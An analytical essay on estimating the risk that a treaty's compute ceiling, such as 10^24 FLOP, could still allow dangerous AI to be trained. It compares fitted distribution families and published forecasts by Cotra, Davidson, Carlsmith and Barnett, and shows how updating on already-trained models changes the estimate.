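Estimates of rare weather from simulations also depend on the chosen family, even though they use far more data. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) describes how to fit a normal curve to simulated values and calculate the probability of an extreme from it. If the family is right, this estimate is less noisy than counting how often the extreme occurs. But every value, including the ordinary ones, helps set the parameters, so the estimate depends on the family being right far out in the tail. Only a distribution with a finite bound can give an estimate of exactly zero, which is why only the log-uniform has zeros in the first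 table.

Because of the same pooling, a judgment about very high compute can change the risk at very low compute. Suppose the analyst becomes less sure that 10^34 FLOP would be enough and raises her 90th percentile to 10^38 but keeps her 10th percentile the same. A lognormal through those two points has a standard deviation of 4.68 OOM. The risk at 10^24 rises from 2.7% to 4.4%, and the ceiling for a 1% risk falls from 10^22.7 to 10^21.1, although she has learned nothing about small training runs. The new curve also has a median of 10^32, two OOM above her own.

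### A Pareto that meets two judgments out of three

A Pareto can't pass through all three points, because it isn't symmetric and has only a floor and an exponent to adjust. We can fit it to the 10th percentile and the median instead. The probability that the threshold lies above x is 10^(−α(x − a)), which must be 0.9 at x = 26 and 0.5 at x = 30. Taking logarithms and subtracting one equation from the other gives 4α = 0.255, so the exponent α is 0.064 and the floor a is 25.3.

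This curve's 90th percentile is near 10^41 FLOP, seven orders of magnitude above the analyst's, and 28% of its probability lies above 10^34, where she put 10%. If she fits the 10th and 90th percentiles instead, the median drops to about 10^28.1, so neither version describes what she believes.

The misfit at the top hardly matters for the ceiling, though. The first version allows a run of about 10^25.35 FLOP at a 1% risk, and the second has its floor at 10^25.6. Both give zero risk at 10^24 because, as with the log-uniform, the fit puts the floor above that point. The analyst named no floor, and she might well object to the fitted one if she saw it.

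### Carlsmith's two numbers

Real forecasters rarely give even three judgments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave two, in an exchange about his report on whether AI systems might seek power. He was answering a question from Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the source of the thought experiment in which developers suddenly receive twelve more OOM. The question is how likely 10^35 FLOP would be to suffice for training transformative AI with the ideas of 2020. That is twelve OOM more than Kokotajlo's rough figure of 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year.

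Carlsmith answered for a slightly different target, systems with advanced capabilities that can plan and that understand their strategic position. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* records that he gave a 65% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough and a 25% chance that 10^29 or less would be. For the 65%, he put 35% on scaled-up language models being enough. If they weren't, he gave 40% to training a brain-sized system on thousands of games, which adds 26 points, and if that failed too, 10% to anything else, which adds about 4. He said he was largely making the numbers up as he went along. He didn't break down the 25%, but remarked that it seemed compatible with spreading the 65% fairly smoothly, so an idea about the curve's shape may already have influenced that estimate.

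A lognormal through both points has a median 9.8 OOM above GPT-3 and a standard deviation of 5.7 OOM. It puts 4.1% of the probability at or below GPT-3's compute, compared with 5.6% for the log-logistic and 7.3% for the log-t with 3 degrees of freedom. A straight line over OOM through the same points rises 6.7 percentage points per OOM and reaches zero at 2.25 OOM above GPT-3, so it puts no probability at or below GPT-3's compute.

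The baseline, GPT-3's training compute, may be higher than Kokotajlo's round number of 10^23 FLOP. A later commenter wrote ten OOM above GPT-3 as 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which implies that GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, half an OOM more. Carlsmith gave his probabilities for fixed totals of 10^29 and 10^35 FLOP, so the higher baseline doesn't change the fitted curves. With that baseline, the lognormal puts 5.0% of its probability at or below GPT-3's compute, and the straight line still puts none.

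The families hardly differ between the two judgments. All four place the median between 9.75 and 9.9 OOM above GPT-3, and the same commenter guessed about ten by eye. They differ more at 10^24 FLOP, where the lognormal gives 6.0% and the straight line gives zero. GPT-3 had been trained by then and was nothing like the system Carlsmith had in mind. That doesn't quite refute the lognormal, since some other technique of 2020 might have done more with the same compute, but Carlsmith never stated a chance of this close to 4%.

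Carlsmith also objected to a log-uniform reading of a different pair of numbers. Kokotajlo had argued that anyone who puts 80% probability within the first twelve extra OOM should put at least 40% within the first six. Carlsmith replied that this seemed to require equal probability for every OOM up to the twelfth, a much stronger demand than avoiding a sharp spike near the twelfth. Kokotajlo answered by drawing the least spiky curve he could with 80% by the twelfth OOM, and it still had to fall steeply after that.

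After seeing the drawing, Carlsmith said that he had read the argument wrongly and too quickly, and that he accepted something close to it for a person who holds 80%. His own figure was 65%, which left him freer to put more than half of it above the sixth OOM. Kokotajlo agreed. All that remains of the objection is that avoiding a spiky distribution doesn't require equal shares. Carlsmith's own pair of figures is an example. Equal shares starting from GPT-3 and reaching 65% at the twelfth OOM would put 32.5% by the sixth, and he put 25%. A log-uniform distribution can match both of his figures only by starting more than two OOM above GPT-3, and he gave no reason to rule out those two OOM.

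Kokotajlo then drew a smooth curve for Carlsmith by adjusting the distribution in Cotra's report until it put 25% within six orders of magnitude (OOM) above GPT-3's compute and 65% within twelve. The curve kept 10% for the possibility that even fifty more OOM would not be enough with the ideas of 2020, whereas a lognormal through the same two points puts almost no probability that high. The curve also put nothing at or below GPT-3's compute, because Kokotajlo placed the 25% in "the next 6 ooms", while Carlsmith had given it for 10^29 FLOP "or less". Kokotajlo asked Carlsmith whether the curve looked right.

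### Tails that come with the tool

A forecaster may choose a family without knowing it. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, published a probability distribution for the arrival date of transformative AI. He had drawn it with the sliders on Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts. The curve gave a 2% chance of arrival before 2030. A reader pointed out that a well-known model gave about 28%, and that doubts about the model should raise a probability as low as 2%. Barnett replied that he should probably have put 3% to 6%, and changed the curve to show 5%. He later revised it to 18%.

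His beliefs had changed much less than the number. He wanted almost no probability before 2027 and a very steep rise after 2026, but the sliders made that shape hard to draw. His earlier curve kept the first years low but put too little probability between 2027 and 2035. To correct this in the later curve, he accepted what he considered an unrealistically high chance before 2027. He described the edit as mostly a better compromise in drawing the curve, though he had also become somewhat more optimistic about how fast hardware could scale up. The curve showed dates and was separate from his estimate of the compute required, but a treaty drafter who took a lower tail from a slider-drawn curve over compute would face the same difficulty.

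In an undated notice, *Numerical question updates*, Metaculus announced that it had replaced the normal curve behind its sliders with a logistic, which has "slightly less punishing tail behavior". Users could leave probability outside a question's range, but they couldn't set the amount, because the software calculated it from the curve. Switching from a normal to a logistic in the running example, with the analyst's three judgments held fixed, would raise the risk at 10^24 from 2.7% to 3.6% and lower the 1% ceiling by 1.1 orders of magnitude.

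In another notice, *New feature*, Metaculus conceded that controls for a centre and a spread made fat tails very difficult to represent, and introduced combinations of up to five bell curves. Under the site's current guidance, forecasters can add up to four independent curves and weight them. That would probably have helped Barnett, but it helps only people who know what tail they want, and the default is still a single curve. The Swift Centre, another forecasting organisation, also starts each quantity forecast as a logistic and lets users switch to drawing by hand.

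Specialist software makes the choice more visible but still has defaults. SHELF is a package for *elicitation*, the practice of turning an expert's judgments into a distribution. According to its manual on RDocumentation, SHELF gives its t curves 3 degrees of freedom unless the user changes the setting, and doesn't estimate this number from the judgments. In the running example, using 5 degrees of freedom instead of 3 would raise the log-t's 1% ceiling from 10^18.9 to 10^20.9, and using 10 would raise it to 10^21.9. An analyst who never opened the settings could therefore shift the ceiling by a few OOM without meaning to.

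She can't leave the decision to the program either. R Documentation's *fitdist {SHELF}* defines the package's best fit as the family with the smallest squared errors at the points the expert judged. MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool* has a similar automatic option. In the running example, a normal and a t curve over OOM both pass exactly through all three points, so both errors are zero and only rounding in the computer could separate them. If the three judgments aren't symmetric, the best fit is likely to be the skew-normal, a lopsided bell curve, according to the SHELF manual. It fits better because it has three parameters to adjust, so the better fit provides no information about 10^24.

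### Asking about the tail directly

More questions about the middle of the distribution won't show which family to use. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows that infinitely many curves, with widely varying tails, fit an expert's median and two quartiles. In the running example, asking the analyst for her 25th percentile wouldn't help, because the lognormal, the log-logistic and the log-t put it at 10^27.9, 10^28.0 and 10^28.1, and no one can judge that finely.

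She should therefore also give a 1st percentile before she sees any curve. The useful quantity is the distance from her median to her 1st percentile divided by the distance from her median to her 10th.

| Family | Ratio of the two distances |
|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 1.2 |
| Lognormal | 1.8 |
| Log-logistic | 2.1 |
| Log-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.8 |

An answer of 10^24 gives a ratio of 1.5, which is too low for any of the bell-shaped curves and too high for the log-uniform. An answer of 10^19 gives 2.75 and fits the log-t. An answer of 10^22 gives 2.0, which is closest to the log-logistic. But an answer half an order of magnitude higher would fit the lognormal better, so the method can't reliably separate those two.

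*Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) reports that people's judgments tend to be worse calibrated the more extreme the percentile, meaning that the stated probabilities match the outcomes less well. This is an objection to asking the analyst for a 1st percentile, and some statisticians therefore prefer to ask only for the values that divide the probability into thirds. But the paper also reports that experts may find moderate percentiles harder to judge, and its own example uses elicited 5th and 95th percentiles. The objection is weaker for a compute ceiling, because if the analyst gives no 1st percentile, the formula will supply one, and the formula isn't based on any knowledge of AI. If she gives reasons for a poor judgment, others can at least dispute them. It makes sense to use her answer to reject families that contradict it by several OOM, but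 not to treat it as a measurement.

The log-uniform fit implies that a dangerous system can't be trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the only support for this is that her three percentiles happen to lie on a line that reaches zero at 10^25. If she has a reason to think some amount of compute is too small, she can combine that floor with a curve that has a tail. For example, if she argues for a floor of 10^20 FLOP, cutting the log-t off there and rescaling the rest reduces the risk at 10^24 from 4.6% to 3.3% and raises the 1% ceiling from 10^18.9 to about 10^22. It also moves her 10th percentile up by about 0.3 OOM, so she would need to refit the curve. This floor also gives zero probability to smaller runs, which some people think might be enough.

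The expert then needs to see what the fit implies. In the clinical-trial procedure, the facilitator shows her the fitted distribution, and she adjusts it until she accepts it. CRAN's *SHELF* (2026) describes software that reports fitted probabilities and percentiles for this purpose. For a compute ceiling, the feedback should cover the low end of the distribution, in terms she can picture. The lognormal implies a 1 in 37 chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous AI. The log-t implies a 1 in 22 chance of that, and a 1 in 100 chance that a thousand A100s could train one in half a minute. She may accept the first of the log-t's implications but find the second absurd, in which case the log-t doesn't represent her beliefs, however well it fits her three points.

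Some experts will have no view even then. Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley, in *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions*, describe a method that doesn't commit to one formula. The facilitator starts with the belief that the expert's curve is roughly shaped like a t distribution, revises that belief with each judgment the expert gives, and calculates how much uncertainty about the curve remains. The analyst could report that uncertainty as a range of risks at 10^24. But where the expert has given no judgments, the result depends mostly on the starting shape, so even this method needs at least one judgment from the part of the curve where the ceiling will be.

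## How published estimates treat low compute

An analyst who doesn't trust her own lower tail could take one from a published estimate of how much compute advanced AI needs. The most detailed is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), and most later models either reuse its distribution or respond to it. These estimates are outdated as forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, finds Cotra's central date in the 2050s no longer plausible. The estimates still matter here because every forecaster had to decide how much probability to put on small training runs.

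None of these estimates was for dangerous AI. Cotra's target was transformative AI, and Davidson's (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, was AI that could readily do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He guesses that AI able to do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would need four orders of magnitude less compute, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. In his strongest case for a fast transition, he says AI that could kill us if misaligned would probably arrive before AI that can do everything.

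If he is right about that, a distribution for AGI gives only a lower bound on the risk at a ceiling. Suppose the dangerous capability needs four orders of magnitude less compute than AGI. Then the risk at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is the probability the AGI distribution assigns to 10^28 FLOP or less.

### Cotra's seven components

Cotra estimated how much training compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Her distribution is a weighted mixture of six hypotheses, each based on a biological quantity, and a seventh component for the chance that all six are too low.

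| Component | What sets the compute | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | a network on the scale of the brain, with feedback over seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | computation on the scale of the brain, with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | as for short, with feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
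| Long-horizon network | as for short, with feedback over months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

The evolution figure is lower than the 10^43 that featured in the dispute over equal shares.

The *horizon* in the three network hypotheses is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. Training compute equals the model's computation per second of experience, times the seconds in each data point, times the number of data points, so a thousandfold longer horizon adds three OOM. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and gave it a log-uniform distribution within each of the three ranges.

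The lifetime hypothesis matters most for a low ceiling. A brain performing 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds performs 10^24 in total, which happens to equal MIRI's ceiling. Cotra thought machines would need more than that, for three reasons. GPT-3 had learned from about a hundred human lifetimes of reading without becoming transformative, babies may inherit useful expectations from evolution, and human-made artefacts tend to cost three to five OOM more to manufacture than natural ones. She settled, "somewhat arbitrarily", on a median three OOM above the brain's total. An earlier version had used roughly one lifetime, which gave the combined distribution two peaks.

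She then spread the lifetime and evolution estimates using skewed lognormals, each with a standard deviation of about five OOM. The lifetime curve has its long tail on the high side and the evolution curve has its on the low side, so each stretches towards the other hypotheses. This is sensible for forecasting dates, but it puts less probability on the low side of the lifetime curve, the component whose low side matters most to a ceiling.

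### The discount for compute already affordable

Even so, the lifetime hypothesis implied a substantial chance that 10^23 FLOP was enough to train a transformative model. DeepMind had used about that much in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, at a cost of around $1 million. Cotra argued that companies would have spent far more if they had expected to get a transformative model. She also argued that if so little compute were enough, somebody would already have built one, or at least something with a massive economic effect.

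She turned this argument into a rule that set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to zero and left everything above 10^27 unchanged. Between those points, the share of probability she kept rises steadily by a quarter with each order of magnitude. She then rescaled each curve to add up to one again. The rule removed about 30% of the lifetime curve, raising its median to about 10^28, and about 10% of the short-horizon curve. The other curves lost less than 5% each.

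A hypothesis that had predicted success at compute levels already tried should also lose credibility as a whole, so Cotra informally accounted for the losses when she set the weights. If a hypothesis loses 30% of its probability, its weight should be multiplied by 0.7 before rescaling, but she described the update against the lifetime hypothesis as almost a factor of two.

Both the rule and the weights matter because the low end of a mixture depends on the components centred on the least compute and on their weights. At 10^24 FLOP, components centred on 10^38 or 10^41 FLOP contribute almost nothing.

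A rough estimate of the effect uses a symmetric bell curve centred on 10^27, with a standard deviation of 5 OOM, for the lifetime curve, and one centred on 10^31, with a standard deviation of 4.5 OOM, for the short-horizon curve. Cotra's rule removes 35% of the first and 10% of the second, close to the losses she reported. Before the rule, 27% of the lifetime curve and 6% of the short-horizon curve lie at or below 10^24. After weighting, they contribute 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points, for a risk of 2.6%. With the rule applied, each contributes less than a tenth of a point, and the risk falls to 0.13%.

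The argument that someone would have done it already divides the risk at MIRI's ceiling by about 20. Raising the weight on the lowest-compute hypothesis from 5% to 10%, taking the difference from the "none of these" component, would add 1.4 percentage points to the risk before this adjustment but only 0.06 after it. At the lower level of 10^20 FLOP, the lifetime curve supplies nearly three quarters of the two curves' combined risk before the adjustment.

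### Was it true that someone would have done it?

In a later forum discussion, after Google released its language model PaLM, one participant said they no longer believed in this advance discount against the lifetime hypothesis. They found PaLM's abilities remarkable enough to suggest that a different training method might have achieved much more with the same data and compute. If so, the absence of transformative AI showed only that nobody had found the right algorithm yet.

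Another participant replied that impressive performance on short tasks doesn't favour the lifetime hypothesis, because it is also expected under the hypotheses with higher compute requirements. Generalisation from short tasks to long ones with unexpectedly little compute would favour it. This participant also saw indirect evidence for Cotra's side, arguing that if general intelligence took so little compute, we would expect bees and mice to have evolved into long-term planners.

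The objection to the discount is strong if the onset means the least compute that *could* produce the system using methods within researchers' reach. AlphaStar shows what DeepMind achieved when it used 10^23 FLOP on a video game. It is much weaker evidence about the best possible use of that compute, and setting the probability there to exactly zero overstates that evidence. The market argument is also weaker for dangerous capabilities that nobody is trying to sell. Still, rejecting the discount entirely would mean learning nothing from years of well-funded attempts, which also seems wrong.

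Astral Codex Ten argues that later experience has ruled out the hypothesis with a horizon of seconds, because existing models can do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet are not AGI. If so, about half the reconstructed risk at 10^24 would disappear. But this seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each training signal, whereas the blog post's evidence, from the evaluation organisation METR, is about the length of the tasks a finished model can complete. Existing models learned mainly by predicting the next word and can now do hours of work. If anything, this suggests that short-horizon training can produce the ability to do long tasks, though developers have also added training on longer tasks.

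The blog post also notes that the high and low anchors cancel out, so keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast date. The anchors don't cancel at the low end of the distribution, because a component centred on 10^41 can raise the median but can't offset the probability that a low-compute component puts below 10^24.

### The wrong rate of progress

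Much of Cotra's framework held up. AI improved mainly through larger training runs, and her assumptions about spending and the price of compute were close. Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error in her dates to algorithmic progress, which she had said she had thought about least. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, and she assumed progress on a transformative model would be even slower. She expected efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but for frontier models it grew by about 200%.

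The same error affects the lower tail, because the distribution is for the algorithms of 2020. Cotra wrote that later years would need more probability at low compute, possibly below 10^23. If algorithmic efficiency grows 30% a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2026 would match a 2020 run of 10^24.7, and the risk in the reconstruction rises from 0.13% to 0.4%. If it grows 200% a year, the same run would match one of 10^26.9, and the risk rises to 2.9%. Neither figure is a current estimate, which should also take into account the results of the much larger models developers have trained since 2020. But anyone who copies a tail from 2020 without adjusting it for algorithmic progress could understate the risk by a factor of 20.

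### Davidson's borrowed tail

In 2023, Davidson built an economic model of how AI would speed up its own development. His median requirement for AGI was about 10^36 FLOP. His summary states this for 2020 algorithms, but *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Epoch AI, which programmed the model, gives it in 2022 FLOP. Two years of algorithmic progress would reduce the compute required by about a quarter of an order of magnitude at the rate Davidson assumed, and by about one order of magnitude if efficiency triples each year.

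The model ran 10,000 simulations, drawing its inputs at random each time. For most inputs, half the probability is spread log-uniformly between a conservative value and the best guess, and the other half between the best guess and an aggressive value, with none outside that range. For the AGI requirement, Davidson instead took Cotra's mixture, moved it up by one order of magnitude because AGI is a higher bar than transformative AI, and cut the chance that more than evolution's compute is necessary from 10% to 4%. If a simulation implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development, the program redrew the other inputs but kept the AGI requirement, because Cotra had already discounted low values and Davidson didn't want to count the same evidence twice.

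Shifting the curve to higher compute also moves the point where it reaches zero, from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP. The distribution therefore assigns zero risk at MIRI's ceiling. That zero combines Cotra's judgment about AlphaStar with Davidson's judgment about how much harder AGI is than transformative AI, and neither judgment was about whether a training run of 10^24 FLOP is safe.

The dates are even less informative about the tail. AGI arrived by early 2025 in 1% of the simulations and by 2043 in half of them (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's documentation, gives a median of 2045). Davidson also tried a more aggressive distribution, which lowered the median requirement by five orders of magnitude to 10^31 FLOP. This brought the median date of full cognitive automation forward by almost ten years, but the 1st percentile moved by less than one year, from 2025.7 to 2024.8. The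 report came out in June 2023, so the earliest dates could not get much earlier. A treaty drafter therefore can't infer a probability at low compute from them.

Davidson also considered letting a model think for longer to compensate for a smaller training run. He thought this could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude (OOM), possibly more. Shifting his curve toward lower compute by three OOM would put some probability below 10^24, because the curve would then reach zero at 10^21.

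*Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of the model, bases its estimate on existing systems instead of the brain. It assumes that AI could already automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, with a central guess of 2.5%, and that the best systems of late 2024 were at about 10^27 *effective* FLOP, a measure that counts gains from better algorithms as extra compute. Davidson had estimated a gap of about six OOM between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them. Adding the rest of that gap to 10^27 gives a requirement of about 10^32, down from 10^36. Together with faster growth in compute and algorithms, the lower requirement moved the estimated date of full automation of the economy from about 2040 to around 2030.

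The update acknowledges that the share of tasks is hard to ground in evidence. It also moves the centre of the distribution without specifying what happens to the lower tail, which matters for a ceiling. If the whole curve shifts down by four orders of magnitude, it reaches zero at 10^20 and puts some probability below MIRI's ceiling. If the floor stays where it was and the rest of the curve is compressed towards it, the risk at 10^24 is still zero.

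### Barnett's two numbers

Barnett's distribution for the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2023 algorithms was centred on about 10^32 FLOP, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. He reckoned that reaching that central estimate would take a little over two more jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

He did not name a distribution family. If his numbers describe a lognormal, the risk is 0.4% at 10^24 FLOP and 2.3% at 10^26. A log-uniform with the same mean and standard deviation of log compute runs from 10^26.8 to 10^37.2 FLOP, so the risk is zero at both levels. At a 1% risk tolerance, the ceiling is 10^25.0 FLOP under the lognormal and 10^26.9 under the log-uniform.

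For a heavy-tailed family, the answer also depends on what Barnett meant by a standard deviation. Under the exact statistical definition, a log-t with 3 degrees of freedom puts 1.0% of its probability at or below 10^24 and permits a ceiling of 10^24.1 at a 1% tolerance. But people often use the term loosely for the range around the centre that holds about two thirds of their probability. The two definitions agree for a bell curve, while for the log-t the loose one gives a wider curve, with 2.5% at or below 10^24 and a 1% ceiling of 10^20.6. The difference would have mattered little for the question Barnett was answering, which was about timelines.

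A commenter under *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the forum version of Davidson's report, thought Davidson's default values were too high. Kokotajlo had set the AGI requirement to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and the commenter believed that the 15th to 85th percentiles among safety researchers would run from 10^29 to 10^33 FLOP. A bell curve through those percentiles puts only 0.014% of its probability at or below 10^24 FLOP, far less than Barnett's lognormal does, although the curve's centre, 10^31 FLOP, is lower than Barnett's.

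That figure isn't a sound estimate of the risk, because the commenter's range describes only how much researchers disagree about a single setting, and each of them is also uncertain about their own answer. If every researcher had a bell curve as wide as Barnett's, averaging the curves would give a standard deviation of about 3.6 OOM and a risk at 10^24 of 2.5%. A survey that collects one best guess from each expert therefore can't provide a lower tail, however many experts take part.

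### Forecasting models since 2025

The revised version of Davidson's model still uses a compute requirement but no longer derives it from the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Epoch's economic model GATE sets its requirement by Cotra's method and predicts AGI in 2034 with its median inputs.

The AI Futures model still measures progress in effective compute, but it now sets the requirement by extrapolating METR's *time horizon*, the length of coding task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The forecasters guess the time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff, then estimate how much more effective compute is needed to reach it, allowing for the trend to speed up or slow down. They consider this better evidence than comparisons with the brain, but concede that benchmark trends sometimes break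 and that many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses.

The change probably improves forecasts of dates, but for a ceiling as low as MIRI's, it removes the little information the older models had about the low-compute tail. A trend that starts from the best existing systems necessarily puts the compute requirement above what those systems used, and 10^24 FLOP was already well below the largest training runs of 2025. The model therefore can't be used to estimate the probability that 10^24 FLOP would already have been enough with a better method.

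The model could help estimate the risk in later years. In most of its simulations, most progress towards AGI comes from software, which would keep lowering the physical compute required while a treaty's ceiling stayed fixed. An analyst could hold the largest training run at 10^24 FLOP in the model and see how many years of software progress it takes to reach a dangerous milestone. This would give a distribution for how long the ceiling prevents that milestone, but she would still need a separate estimate of the risk on the day the treaty takes effect.

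## Updating on models that have already been trained

An estimate of the risk on the day a treaty takes effect can draw on the models that developers have trained by then. There are thousands of them, and as far as anyone knows, none is a superintelligence. This should lower the estimated risk from small training runs. The size of the reduction depends on how likely it is that a dangerous capability has gone unnoticed or untried, and that likelihood can matter more than the choice of distribution family.

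### What a verdict on one model rules out

If a developer trains a model with compute C and it proves dangerous, the onset is at or below C, because that model shows C is enough. A safe model shows only that one recipe failed to produce a dangerous system at C. The onset depends on the best recipe available at that date, so a safe model puts it above C only if nobody could have built a dangerous system with the same compute. We first assume this condition holds, then relax it.

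In both cases the analyst discards the part of her distribution that the evidence excludes and rescales the rest to add up to one. With c = log10(C):

onset above C: P(D ≤ 10^x) = (F(x) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c)) for x above c, and zero otherwise

onset at or below C: P(D ≤ 10^x) = F(x) / F(c) for x up to c

The largest training run with a published compute estimate is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (September 2025) quoted that estimate, and a year later Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

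In the running example, the analyst's invented percentiles are at 10^26, 10^30 and 10^34 FLOP. Her lognormal puts 14.5% of the probability at or below 5 × 10^26 and 23.0% at or below 5 × 10^27. If the onset has not come by 5 × 10^26, the chance that it comes in the next OOM, called the *hazard per OOM*, is 8.5/85.5, or 10.0%. The table gives the hazard for each family, and what would follow if a model at 5 × 10^26 had proved dangerous instead.

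| Family | Hazard in the next OOM, if no onset up to 5 × 10^26 | 1% ceiling in that case | Risk at 10^24, if onset is at or below 5 × 10^26 | 1% ceiling in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 12.0% | 6.1 × 10^26 | 0 | 10^25.0 |
| Lognormal | 10.0% | 6.5 × 10^26 | 19% | 10^20.7 |
| Log-logistic | 9.3% | 6.7 × 10^26 | 25% | 10^18.0 |
| Log-t | 8.5% | 7.0 × 10^26 | 34% | 10^7.5 |

Perfect evidence of safety removes nearly all the disagreement between the distributions. The ceilings for a 1% risk used to span more than six orders of magnitude, and now the highest is only 16% above the lowest. The log-t, formerly the strictest family, is now the most permissive. The risk below the ceiling now comes from the range just above 5 × 10^26, which lies between the analyst's 10th percentile and her median. She gave judgments on either side of this range, so the formulas differ little within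 it.

Evidence of danger has the opposite effect. It multiplies every risk below 5 × 10^26 FLOP by the same factor, about seven in the three smooth families, so the shape of the lower tail still comes from the chosen formula. An analyst who learned that a dangerous model existed would want to know how much less compute could produce another, but her probability that 10^24 FLOP is enough could be anywhere from zero to one in three, depending on which family she chose.

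### How reliable the record has to be

Real evidence of safety falls short of the ideal. Let q be the chance that the record would look just as clean if the onset were in fact at or below 5 × 10^26, because nobody had found the right method or nobody had noticed what a model could do. For x up to c, the risk becomes

P(D ≤ 10^x | clean record) = qF(x) / (1 − (1 − q)F(c))

With q at 10%, the risk at 10^24 FLOP is 0.3% under the lognormal and 0.5% under the log-t, and the 1% ceiling falls between 10^25.6 and 10^25.9 FLOP for all four families. With q at 50%, those risks rise to 1.5% and 2.4%, and the 1% ceilings are far apart again, at 10^25.2 for the log-uniform, 10^23.5 for the lognormal, 10^22.8 for the log-logistic and 10^21.3 for the log-t.

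After the update, the ceiling sits roughly where the *original* distribution reached the tolerance divided by q, the chance of a miss. For a 1% tolerance and a q of 10%, that is close to the 10th percentile, which the analyst has estimated directly. A larger q lowers the ceiling into the part of the curve that comes only from the formula. Updating on the record therefore makes the choice of distribution family matter little to the ceiling, as long as q is no more than about ten times the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1%, q would have to be 1% or less, which seems very hard to defend.

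A constant q is crude because it makes a miss as likely at 10^20 FLOP as at 10^26, although far more people have been able to afford the smaller run and have had longer to try it. Cotra's discount for already affordable compute handles this better, since it amounts to a q that rises linearly with log compute from zero at 10^23 FLOP to one at 10^27.

Her rule removes 6.7% of the total probability from the fitted lognormal, nearly all of it in the region that matters to a ceiling. The risk at 10^24 FLOP falls from 2.7% to 0.2%, a factor of about twelve. Replacing the lognormal with the log-t, without the rule, changes that risk by a factor of only 1.7. Once the rule is applied, the choice of family matters little. The lognormal, the log-logistic and the log-t all give a risk of about 0.2%, and the 1% ceilings for the four families lie between 10^24.8 and 10^25.2 FLOP.

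The analyst has to worry about the discount rule instead. If the discount reached zero at 10^21 FLOP rather than 10^23, and still ended at 10^27, the lognormal's risk at 10^24 would be 0.9%, four times as high. Cotra chose 10^23 based on her judgment of what companies would have done with cheap compute in 2020. The data don't determine that point, just as the analyst's three percentiles don't determine the tail of her distribution. But the discount at least rests on a claim about the world that people can debate.

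### Capabilities that nobody noticed

They can argue, for example, over how well developers know what their models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the company's internal measurements of its models' log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, the company saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. OpenAI could not have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. It expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that he can't name them in advance and that the company's present tests may miss them.

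Someone who tested GPT-4 on its release in 2023 might have concluded that its compute could not produce the abilities of a 2025 reasoning model. That verdict would have reflected the methods of the time, and later methods would have overturned it. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 could already use chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps) productively, which prompted the company to develop the training that led to modern reasoning models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, scored little better than GPT-4 on that measure. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pre-training.

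Perplexity is an imperfect guide. OpenAI concedes that it doesn't capture gains from reasoning. thezvi adds that it varies with the dataset and with how a model divides text into tokens, and doubts that perplexity alone explains the mathematical jump. Those doubts don't help the case for a small q. If the best internal measure of a model's general ability is this loosely tied to what the model can do, passed safety tests are an even weaker basis for ruling out every danger threshold below its training compute.

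The tests themselves have drawn criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. METR objected to the argument, so the conclusion may still be true, but for an analyst setting q, an unsupported verdict of "safe" is much weaker evidence than a supported one.

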